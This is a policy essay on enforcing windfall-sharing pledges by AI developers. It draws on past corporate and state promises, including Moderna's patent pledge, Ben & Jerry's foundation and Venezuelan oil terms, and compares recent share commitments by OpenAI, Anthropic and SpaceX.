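A company that absorbs a pledge's signatory in a merger normally takes on its contracts, but a company that buys only the signatory's technology normally does not. The contract could forbid the signatory to sell or license its main technology unless the buyer signs the pledge too, but a buyer that didn't know about this ban might still keep what it had bought. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge raises the possibility that publicizing a pledge widely would make it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. Bridge also raises the idea of regular disclosures by the company and a list of acts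 that would automatically entitle the distributor to sue. Such a list would help a lot if it meant the distributor didn't have to prove what the company's leaders had known.

**AI systems that obey the law.** Leike's critique partly inspired O'Keefe's later work on this idea. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and others that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. If such agents did most of a company's work, a board that wanted to bribe a judge or falsify its accounts would have trouble doing so. This would help most against a company that tried to overpower the courts, and less against avoidance, much of which is legal. A company that could retrain its own agents might also remove the restriction.

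*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats it as an open question how to make AI systems obey the spirit of the law as well as the letter, and loopholes arise where the two differ. It also points out that legal concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI. That could matter if the distributor had to prove that the company sold its technology to escape the pledge. If an AI system had suggested the sale as one of a hundred ways to raise shareholders' returns, there might be no email showing that the company intended to escape it.

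### Who may change the terms

A pledge that is hard to change may become unsuitable as the world changes. World GDP could grow so fast that no company ever reached the thresholds, or the distributor's charter might commit it to fighting diseases that no longer existed. But a pledge that the company could change freely would commit it to very little.

A fixed rule can allow for some change. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, point out that a rule on flood relief could forbid it entirely or allow up to 10% of a home's value. The payment schedule is similarly flexible because the amount owed varies with profit and world GDP, but it can respond only to things its drafters thought to measure. Buol and Vaughan think discretion works better when surprises are likely and the people in charge are independent or have a reputation for keeping their word. After a windfall, a board would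 face many surprises, but it would not be independent of the shareholders who wanted the money.

O'Keefe's general solution is for the parties to agree now to be bound by decisions made later, within limits set in advance. Who makes those decisions is therefore crucial.

If the company decides how much to pay, its directors will be tempted to cut the payments as soon as they become large. Giving the company a right to raise the payments but never lower them would be harmless, and would let a generous board improve on poor early terms.

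If the distributor can change the payments, the company will not sign unless increases are limited. If the distributor can only reduce them, its managers become a target for pressure. Leaving that power out of the contract doesn't solve the problem, because the two parties can normally change a contract by agreement, and O'Keefe notes that they usually cannot give up this right. A company that won over the managers could therefore escape even a pledge that forbade amendments. It would be better to put the restriction in the distributor's own charter, which could require a court, or a second distributor in another country, to approve any reduction.

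An independent body has less to gain from changing the terms in either direction. For a technical question, such as how to measure profit after accounting rules change, the contract could refer the matter to an expert. It should name an institution to choose the expert, because anyone it named now might have died, retired or developed a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arose. Construction projects often use a dispute board, usually three neutral specialists whom the parties choose at the start. A board for a windfall pledge would have decades to learn the company's business, but its members could also become friendly with the company over that time.

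Arbitration is more formal than going to an expert or a dispute board, but an international treaty makes arbitrators' awards enforceable in most countries. Someone who wins by either of the other methods may have to go to court before collecting. Arbitration is therefore the best choice for enforcing payment against a company with assets worldwide, though experts could still settle technical points.

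Whoever has the power to revise a pledge will need precise instructions. In 1981 a federal court in New York refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on renewing a contract, because the judge had no standard for measuring their efforts. A clause allowing any revision that fairness required might fail for the same reason. A 1994 model agreement for oil exploration in Qatar was more definite. If new laws changed the company's financial position, both sides had to negotiate a solution that maintained the agreement's "economic equilibrium". A windfall pledge could require that, after any revision, a company with the same profit relative to the world economy would still pay roughly the same share of that profit. Whoever revised the pledge could then replace an obsolete measure of world GDP but could not halve the company's payments.

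O'Keefe notes that each side's bargaining power depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If a request for revision suspended the payments, the company in the 2060 example would keep more than $1.3 billion for every day it prolonged the dispute. The original schedule should therefore stay in force until the independent body decides.

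## What happened to similar promises once the money came

No company has owed a large sum under a windfall pledge, so evidence on whether a company would keep one must come from other promises to share a gain. Drug companies made two such promises during the Covid pandemic, before anyone knew whether their vaccines would work. Other examples involve an ice cream maker, a search engine company, some of the world's richest people and an oil-producing state.

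### Two vaccine promises

Moderna, an American biotech company, gave up something valuable before it knew what it was worth, as a company signing a windfall pledge would. On October 8, 2020, it announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-related patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. This let rivals use its patented technology without permission or payment. At the time, Moderna had no commercial product, and no Covid vaccine had been approved in Europe or the United States.

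The patents soon covered a huge market. Comirnaty, the vaccine made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, has reportedly brought in more than $75 billion since the start of 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*. On March 7, 2022, Moderna "updated" its promise, saying it would never enforce its patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries but expected manufacturers elsewhere to pay for a licence. That September it sued Pfizer and BioNTech.

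Pfizer and BioNTech argued in the English High Court that Moderna's promise had lasted until May 5, 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the Covid emergency over. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards ruled that Moderna had consented to their use of its patents, but only for the 17 months until it changed its mind. He found that no contract prevented this, because Moderna had made no offer in the legal sense, and Pfizer and BioNTech had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. The two companies admitted that they had not relied on the promise, since they were already developing their vaccine and had agreed to supply it to the British government.

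Richards also relied on a paragraph at the end of Moderna's announcement, which warned that its statements about the future were "neither promises nor guarantees". American companies routinely include this warning to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Richards called the wording largely boilerplate, but concluded that a reasonable reader would take it to mean Moderna could change its mind. The law professor Jorge Contreras made this point in the title of *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024). A listed AI developer would probably attach the same warning to a press release about sharing its windfall, and its lawyers could later cite it to argue that the company was free to change its mind.

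Moderna had also never defined the end of the pandemic. It argued in court that the pandemic ended separately in each country once vaccines were plentiful, which in Britain would have been July 2021. Richards rejected this because a pandemic is by definition worldwide. He preferred the WHO's date if he had to choose, but found that Moderna's announcement gave no reliable way to work out a date. Moderna could therefore claim damages for the 14 months between its update and the WHO's decision. The Court of Appeal upheld one of the patents in August 2025, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). JUVE Patent reports that Moderna wants damages for all sales after March 8, 2022.

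The promise still gave Pfizer and BioNTech a defence for those 17 months, and Richards thought it signalled to other manufacturers that Moderna would probably agree to a proper contract if asked. Such a contract could have fixed the end date and removed Moderna's right to withdraw.

AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, promised to sell the Covid-19 vaccine it developed with Oxford University at no profit during the pandemic. According to Quartz, Sarah Gilbert, one of the Oxford scientists behind the vaccine, had pushed for the promise and wanted it to be permanent for low-income countries. WRAL's *AstraZeneca Says It Will Start Profiting From Its Vaccine* reported that governments paid around $3 or $4 a shot, though the company's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, put the price at about $5.

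In November 2021 AstraZeneca said it would start making a modest profit on new orders. Its vaccine sales had reached $1 billion in a single quarter, but Pfizer and Moderna had earned far more. Soriot said the virus was becoming endemic, meaning that people would have to learn to live with it. He added that the company had always planned to make a profit at this stage (Gosling, 2021). Covid cases were rising in many countries at the time (Bloomberg News, *Astra moves to profit from vaccine as earnings fall short*, 2021), and the WHO did not end its emergency for almost another 18 months.

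AstraZeneca kept the parts of its promise that were in contracts. Fortune (2021) reported that it still had hundreds of millions of doses to deliver at no profit under existing orders, and that low-income countries could keep buying at cost under its agreement with Oxford. The company changed only the part it could end without anyone else's agreement. It also stood to gain fairly little from the change. Soriot gave 20% as a normal profit margin for the industry. At that margin, a dose that cost $5 would sell for $6.25, so the promise was costing AstraZeneca at most about $1.25 a dose.

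### An ice cream company that paid for 24 years

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000. Ben & Jerry's was a small business that had made $13.5 million in operating income the year before (Unilever 2000) and gave 7.5% of its profits to charity. In the merger agreement, Unilever promised that the company would keep funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes grants to activist groups. It also left the company's social mission to a board with a majority of independent directors, and agreed not to remove any of those directors unless most of them asked it to. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, later said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

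Unilever paid the Ben & Jerry's Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years under a formula in the agreement, according to the foundation's court filing, *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2026). Ben & Jerry's present owner, Magnum, puts the total at $60 million, Just Food (2026) reported. The foundation's figure averages about $2.8 million a year, compared with the roughly $1 million that 7.5% of operating income would have come to in 1999.

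A political dispute ended the payments. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Unilever then sold the rights to the brand there without the independent directors' consent. The directors sued and settled in December 2022. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring Ben & Jerry's statements about the war in Gaza.

In April 2025, five days after the directors expanded their complaint, Unilever demanded the first-ever audit of its payments to the foundation and threatened to withhold money the directors had already approved. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that the auditors found weaknesses in the foundation's financial controls and governance, and that the foundation disputes this. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, whose new rules forced out the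 independent chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. In July 2026 the foundation said it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless it won in court.

In a September 2026 filing, Magnum alleged that Mittal had steered about $350,000 of the foundation's money to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Mittal's lawyer called the filing an attempt at intimidation. If the allegation is true, the foundation needed closer supervision, but the company that owed the money was a poor choice of supervisor because it was also the defendant in the directors' lawsuit.

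Both sides rely on the same clause in the merger agreement, under which Ben & Jerry's "shall continue" its annual contributions unless the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation stops being "reasonably acceptable" to Conopco, the Unilever subsidiary that made the purchase. Magnum claims that the clause lets it stop at its own discretion after ten years. The foundation replies in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the word "discretion" does not appear in the clause, and that "reasonably" would be pointless if the owner could stop whenever it liked.

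The clause might have mattered less if the foundation had had a clear right to sue. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement did not allow the independent directors or the foundation to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Ben & Jerry's itself is unlikely to sue the parent company that controls it. The parties had agreed in 2000 that a breach would cause "irreparable damage" and that the injured side could ask for specific performance. A distributor would want that remedy most, but can't get it without the right to bring the case.

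Castel let the claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement go ahead. The directors say Unilever still owes $2.5 million for donations and promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors were parties to the settlement, which states the amounts, and they can sue over these payments on their own behalf. The court has not yet decided whether Unilever owes the money.

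Saving $2.8 million a year is very unlikely to have been Unilever's main motive, since it was spending heavily on lawyers and auditors. A distributor could fall out with a signatory in the same way, for example by funding a campaign to regulate AI. The contract should therefore give the signatory no right to judge the distributor's work and leave supervision to an outsider, such as the "contract plaintiff" described earlier.

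### Recipients that the giver controls

Google's founders announced a foundation in 2004, in their letter to investors for the company's stock market listing. They hoped it would "eclipse Google itself in terms of overall world impact". In January 2005, Google planned to give the foundation 1% of the company's stock that year, 2.7 million shares then worth more than $500 million, and 1% of its profit, according to the Associated Press' *Google to Launch a Foundation* (2005). Google was already highly profitable, so the plan did not depend on an unlikely gain. Because it was only a plan and the recipient was Google's own foundation, nobody outside the company could insist on the money.

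Google's accounts for 2005 record a contribution of $90 million to the foundation, less than a fifth of the value of the planned shares. Google also created Google.org, a division of the company that made its own grants and investments. Each 2005 Google share has since split into 40. If the foundation had received the 2.7 million shares at the start and kept them, it would now own 108 million, worth $21.6 billion at $200 a share. Google could say it has supported good causes in many other ways, but the company decided how much to give and when, rather than the foundation.

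The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is the best-known promise by rich individuals. Its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Most were already billionaires, so they were not promising a share of an improbable fortune. The pledge is public but not legally binding. By 2025 it had 256 signers, counting each couple or family once, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank.

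Of the 57 original signers, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported from the study. They had given about $4.76 billion and had about $2.92 billion left. The other living signers can still keep the promise in their wills, so the 22 who have died are a better test. Only eight of them gave away at least half, according to The Wealth Advisor.

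Even the money that signers have given has not necessarily reached anyone who needs it. Almost 80% of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). The donors can't take that money back, but they or people they chose can usually decide where it goes and how quickly. Chief executives who control where a company's windfall payments go are in a similar position.

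It is also hard to tell whether signing changes how much people give. The investor George Soros never signed, yet he has given away 76% of his wealth by Forbes's estimate. Buffett, who helped start the pledge, has given away 30%, though that came to more than $60 billion. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, is the only original signer to have given away everything, about $8 billion. But he had moved almost all of his business interests into charitable foundations in 1984, long before the pledge existed.

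Founders Pledge, a London charity, is closer in form to a windfall pledge. Entrepreneurs sign a legally binding promise to give away a share of their personal proceeds if they sell their company. They sign while a big sale is still unlikely, a named charity holds the promise, and the money falls due when the founder has cash. Most start-ups never sell for much, so a low ratio of money paid to money promised would not show that founders had broken their word. Shareholders have no reason to fight the promise because it covers only the founder's own money.

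### When a government reopens the deal

Governments have also broken promises when a windfall arrived, and oil is the best-studied case. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to seize foreign companies' oil businesses when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

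One explanation is that neither the government nor the oil company can make a believable promise. The government can't commit to leaving the company alone, and the company can't commit to paying high taxes if the oil price rises. When the price does rise, seizing the oilfields may bring the government more than anything the company can credibly offer. The government may then seize them even though it will run them less well, leaving the two sides together poorer than if they had found a way to share the extra income.

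Venezuela withdrew its generous terms for foreign oil companies in stages. In the 1990s, when oil was cheap, it charged them a royalty of only 1% on heavy oil from the Orinoco region to persuade them to build expensive plants there. After prices recovered, it raised the royalty to 16.67% in 2004 and demanded majority control of the projects in 2007. On a $60 barrel, the change in the royalty alone raised the government's share from 60 cents to $10. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the new terms and lost their projects. In 2019 an arbitration panel awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion, and the company then had to pursue Venezuela's assets in foreign courts to collect it.

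A windfall pledge would suffer less from the problem of the 1% royalty, because the pledge's rates rise with profits. If a company's contract already required it to pay much more when profits were high, a government would have a weaker case for abandoning the rules. But the payments would go to a distributor, and a government short of money might want them for itself. Distributors could also have trouble collecting. ConocoPhillips had a strong legal claim and an award in its favour but still could not easily make a sovereign state pay. A company is usually easier to collect from, unless a government is protecting it.

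### What went with payment

The table compares the promises by how certain the gain was and whether anyone could enforce them.

| Promise | Prospects when made | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's patents | Very uncertain | Nobody, once Moderna withdrew it | Withdrawn for richer countries after 17 months |
| AstraZeneca, sales at cost during the pandemic | Very uncertain | Buyers, for orders already signed | Honoured on signed orders, ended for new ones |
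| AstraZeneca, sales at cost to low-income countries | Very uncertain | Oxford, under its agreement | Kept when the company moved to profit |
| Ben & Jerry's Foundation | Steady, modest profits | Not the foundation on the company's behalf | Paid for 24 years, then stopped |
| Google's foundation | Already very profitable | Nobody outside Google | $90 million in 2005, against shares worth over $500 million |
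| Giving Pledge | Signers already rich | Nobody | 8 of 22 dead original signers gave half |
| Venezuela's oil terms | Low oil prices | Oil companies, through arbitration | Rewritten when prices rose |

AstraZeneca's two promises make the best comparison because the company, vaccine and managers were the same, and profit became possible at the same time. AstraZeneca kept the low price where it had an agreement with Oxford and ended it where it had made only a general commitment. This is good evidence that a contract with a named party helps, although the promises differed in other ways. Low-income countries could not have paid much, so AstraZeneca gave up less by keeping its word to them, and breaking it would have looked worse. Moderna also kept its promise for poorer countries, and it had no contract with anyone.

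Ben & Jerry's had a contract that named the foundation, but the payments still stopped. Being named in a contract is of little use to a recipient that can't sue or whose funding depends on the payer's approval. As a party to the Windfall Clause, the distributor should have the right to sue, which the foundation lacked.

The evidence that early transfer helps is weaker. Feeney gave away everything after moving the assets out of his reach, while Google kept its shares and gave much less than it had planned. But Feeney was unusually generous to begin with, since he was willing to hand over a fortune in 1984, and he might have given it away later anyway. The transfer kept him from taking the money back, but nobody can know whether he would have wanted to.

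Moderna and AstraZeneca made pandemic promises without a clear end date, and each decided that its promise had run its course well before the WHO declared the emergency over. These cases show what happens without an end date, but not that having one makes a company pay. A windfall pledge has a precise trigger based on world GDP, but that precision doesn't help if the company can decide what counts as profit. A contract that left that definition to the company's own accountants would be the nearest equivalent of a promise with no end date.

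### What a handful of cases can and cannot support

These cases are not a random sample, because broken or disputed promises get into the newspapers and the courts, while a company that quietly pays its foundation every year attracts little attention. Three of the six parties or groups that made the promises in the table (Moderna, Venezuela and the owners of Ben & Jerry's) openly withdrew or stopped something they had promised. Even if the six had been drawn at random, they would be too few to show how often promises fail, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 12% to 88%.

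The sums are also tiny compared with a windfall, and nobody in these cases had to hand over a tenth of the profits of the richest company in history. In the 2060 example, a signatory would owe $488 billion a year. At that rate, it would owe as much every 73 minutes as Unilever paid the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 24 years. Even Buffett's $60 billion, given over many years, is about an eighth of one year's payment.

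This makes the failures more informative than the successes. A company that pays $2.8 million a year for decades may not think the sum is worth disputing, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would pay $488 billion. When a company withdraws a promise with much less at stake, it shows that the legal gap it used is real, and a larger sum would give the next company more reason to look for the same gap. Moderna's boilerplate and the foundation's missing right to sue are therefore worth fixing in any windfall contract.

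Bigger payments also attract more attention, however, and governments that expected a share of a trillion-dollar windfall would watch a signatory far more closely than anyone watched Google's foundation. In the case with the most money at stake, Venezuela broke its deal with the oil companies, and a state is much harder to sue than a company. None of the cases involves a private company refusing to pay a sum that whole countries were counting on.

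## What AI developers have promised so far

As of December 2026, no AI developer has publicly signed a pledge that ties its payments to a share of world GDP. In 2023, Larks knew of no signatory with a legally binding trust, and that does not appear to have changed. Developers have instead handed over shares, promised to hand over more, or suggested that a government set up a fund to hold them. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which it gave up in 2025, came closest to a windfall pledge.

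### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Most of a true windfall would have gone to its nonprofit, which had signed no contract to share the money worldwide. In a May 2025 letter to staff, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a field with many strong competitors. When OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation that October, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim for about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The exchange leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI does well but not spectacularly, because investors would have taken most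 of the money under the cap, and worse off if OpenAI earns a windfall. Even so, if the Foundation kept its 26%, it would have a claim on more profit than the Windfall Clause would collect until OpenAI's profit passed about 13% of world GDP.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, gave Microsoft rights to everything OpenAI built short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

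The $100 billion test was very different from a windfall pledge. The figure was a total, and even a company that earned that much in one year would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. The test also concerned what the systems *could* earn, so applying it would have required a forecast. If it had been met, Microsoft would have lost access to new technology without any benefit to the public. The companies also changed the terms before the test mattered. In October 2025 they announced that independent experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if OpenAI had reached it. A company and a distributor could change a windfall trigger just as easily if nobody else had to agree.

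### A stake for the American public

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use their systems, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including people who own no shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (2026). OpenAI recommended the fund to the government but did not promise to pay for it.

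OpenAI was also talking with the Trump administration about donating some of its own shares. Altman first raised the idea in 2025, and the talks became public in June 2026. OpenAI might donate the shares to start such a fund, but the two sides had not decided on any terms, according to Recently Heard's *Trump Administration, OpenAI Discussing Possible Government Stake*, which carried CNBC's report. In July the Financial Times put the possible gift at 1% to 5% of the company. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a gift of that size would be worth roughly $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion. The two sides do not appear to have reached an agreement by early December.

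According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to give the public a share of the gains from AI. But at OpenAI's value in June, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each person would get about $5 a year. The payments would become substantial only if OpenAI became many times more valuable.

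Critics see a political motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that the deal could shield OpenAI from regulation just before its stock market listing. It could also give the government, as a shareholder, a reason to rescue the company with public money. A 5% stake is probably too small to cause a bailout by itself, since a government would care more about lost jobs and unfinished data centres than about a $42.5 billion investment. The bailout worry applies more to the 50% stake in Senator Sanders's bill, which would come with votes and board seats.

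Sanders and Altman discussed a public fund when they met in June. A bill that would take half of a company's shares has not become law, but it gives the company an obvious reason to offer 5%.

### Anthropic's fund

The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was not in talks to donate shares to the government. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote in June that the main challenge in a world of rapid growth would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". In October Anthropic announced the public benefit fund, which the company itself would own.

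By the time of the listing in November, the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, or 5% of the company. They were worth about $80 billion at $95 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The board may give the fund another 2% of the company once the share price passes $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price of $83. Fortune reported that on December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the listing price, or around $120. If they rise by another 4%, the board will be able to give the fund some 340 million more shares, worth about $42 billion.

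The later steps are less clear because "every 50% increase" could mean 50% above the previous milestone or an additional 50% of the original price each time. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether the fund's stake had a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

The two readings would give very different results by the time of a windfall. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at its listing as $1.5 trillion. A company with profits of 1% of world GDP, valued at twenty times after-tax earnings, would be worth around $20 trillion, about 13 times as much. If each milestone is 50% above the last, Anthropic would have passed six by then, and the fund could own 17% of the company. If each milestone adds half of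 the original price, it would have passed 24, and the fund could own 53%. The Windfall Clause would collect less than 1% of profit at that point.

The fund could be much more generous than the Windfall Clause, but its stake increases only when the directors decide to add shares. On its website, Anthropic nevertheless describes "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows".

Because Anthropic owns the fund, it controls the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. The fund is a limited liability company instead of a charity. Business Today reports that this is meant to let it support both nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. The structure also exempts the fund from the rule that ordinary private foundations in the United States must generally pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which would be about $4 billion a year on the fund's $80 billion.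 The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, or 0.25% of its holdings.

Some of the criticism of the fund is mistaken. The fund started with 5% of Anthropic's equity. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity in the company it owns, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, but that figure also counts what the founders and staff have pledged. The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, so the investor Vijar Kohli was wrong to object that whoever ran the fund would gain voting power over Anthropic. Sacks also said it remains to be seen whether the fund will serve the public good, which is a fair point.

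### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the listing price, that 80% was worth $112 billion, and the shares they would keep were worth about $28 billion in total. Public accounts of the pledge mention no recipient or deadline, so it is hard to see who could sue if a founder changed their mind, a weakness the Giving Pledge shares.

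The founders could keep the promise without losing control of Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports from the draft prospectus that they jointly direct a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on important corporate matters. That share keeps its power however many ordinary shares the founders give away. Founders of other companies often hold on to shares to keep their votes, so this arrangement removes one reason to delay a gift. It also gives the people who made the promise great influence over the company for a long time.

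When employees give shares to charity, Anthropic donates three more for each share if they have worked there long enough, and one more if not. According to UA.News, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges made before September 30. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion. Employees who pledge shares also receive special voting shares roughly in proportion, according to thezvi, which gives them some influence over the company.

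These gifts account for most of the 20% that Anthropic says it has committed to the public good. By the figures above, the fund holds 5% of the company, the founders have pledged about 8%, the company has reserved about 3%, and employees have pledged a little over 1%, for a total of between 17% and 18%.

Charities may have to wait for the money. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will probably use donor-advised funds, which hold the money until the donor recommends a charity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations did, but he says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

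The donors will also choose the causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. That may well be an excellent use of the money, but the people who lose work to AI will have no say in the choice.

### Other companies

On October 19, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk said he would give every child in the United States one of his SpaceX shares in 2027, without explaining how, according to The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026). Musk, who runs SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, had already told Anthropic to give shares "directly to the public". IBTimes UK's *Musk Said His Kids Wouldn't Automatically Get Company Shares* (2026) calculated that the gift would have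 been worth up to $10.7 billion at the time, or about 1.1% of the shares he was reported to own.

SpaceX gave the details on November 25. It would issue one new share to every active Trump Account, a tax-advantaged savings account for American children, and Musk would match the number from his own holdings. Roy reports in *One from the company and one from me personally* that Musk said the company's shares would arrive in December and his own the following June, when he is free to transfer them. The Guardian put the total value at $18 billion, which is about $250 each if spread over 73 million children. The wording had also changed from "every kid in America" to every account active at the time.

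This gift has no connection with AI profits, and SpaceX has not said that a larger windfall would lead to larger gifts. Musk called the original plan "the first of many", which does not commit him to any specific gift. But once the shares reach the children's accounts, they belong to the children, so in that respect the gift is more complete than Anthropic's transfer to its own fund.

Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have made a comparable promise about AI profits. The old plan for Google's foundation and the pledge by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan to give away their Facebook shares both predate the current AI boom. All three companies already make large profits. If one of them, or a chip supplier such as NVIDIA, earns the windfall, Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises would not oblige it to share.

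### How the promises compare

The table sets these promises and proposals beside the Windfall Clause and the Sanders bill.

| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Size | Recipient | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020, no signatory) | Annual profit above 0.1% of world GDP | 1% to 50% of the profit in each bracket | Independent distributor | The distributor | Company and distributor together |
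| OpenAI's cap (2019 to 2025) | Investors reach their maximum return | Everything above the cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI | OpenAI, its nonprofit and investors, who replaced it |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant (2025) | None for the shares; a more than tenfold rise in share price after 15 years for the warrant | About 26% at first, plus an undisclosed number of shares | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, which controls OpenAI | Company and Foundation together |
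| OpenAI's possible gift to the US government (2026) | An agreement with the government | 1% to 5% of shares | A public fund for Americans | Nobody yet | OpenAI and the government |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (2026) | Listing, then each 50% rise in value | 5% of shares, then up to 2% each time | A company that Anthropic owns | No outside recipient | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | None | 80% of their shares | Charities they choose | Apparently nobody | Each founder |
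| Anthropic's matching of staff gifts | An employee gives shares | One or three shares for each one given | Charities the staff choose | Probably the staff who pledged | Anthropic, for future pledges |
| SpaceX and Musk (2026) | Dates in December 2026 and June 2027 | Two shares per child | American children with active accounts | Apparently nobody before the transfer | SpaceX and Musk |
| Sanders bill (2026) | The bill becomes law | Half the shares of the largest AI companies | A public fund for Americans | US government | Congress |

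The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is the nearest existing equivalent of a windfall pledge. It gives a separate organisation the right to more of OpenAI if the company succeeds beyond most investors' expectations. But the Foundation also controls OpenAI, and when the warrant was created in 2025, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If OpenAI refused to issue the shares, the Foundation's directors would have to take action against a company that most of them helped to run. The Foundation may also spend the money as it sees fit within its mission, while a distributor would have to follow rules set in advance by the contract.

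Gifts of shares avoid the problem of reinvested profits and don't require agreement on a measure of world GDP. But unlike the pledge, a gift of a fixed number of shares doesn't take a larger fraction when the company earns far more than expected. Anthropic's fund is designed to take a larger fraction in that case, but the board can stop it growing.

### The companies' case and their critics'

Anthropic's best argument is that its fund already has assets. If the company had signed the Windfall Clause instead, it would have owed nothing in 2026, and probably nothing for years. Anthropic also argues that it needs flexibility because nobody knows what AI will do to jobs. It wrote in its announcement that "bolder approaches may be needed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. A fund committed to retraining programmes would be of little use if AI could soon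 do the new jobs as well. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. This answers part of Larks's worry about chief executives spending donations on politics.

Critics mainly complain that Anthropic has kept the power to decide what counts as a public benefit. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said its plans leave it wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic gave its fund 5% while investors were eager to buy its shares. Such a decision will be harder if a rival is overtaking it and the directors want every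 available share for recruiting researchers or raising money.

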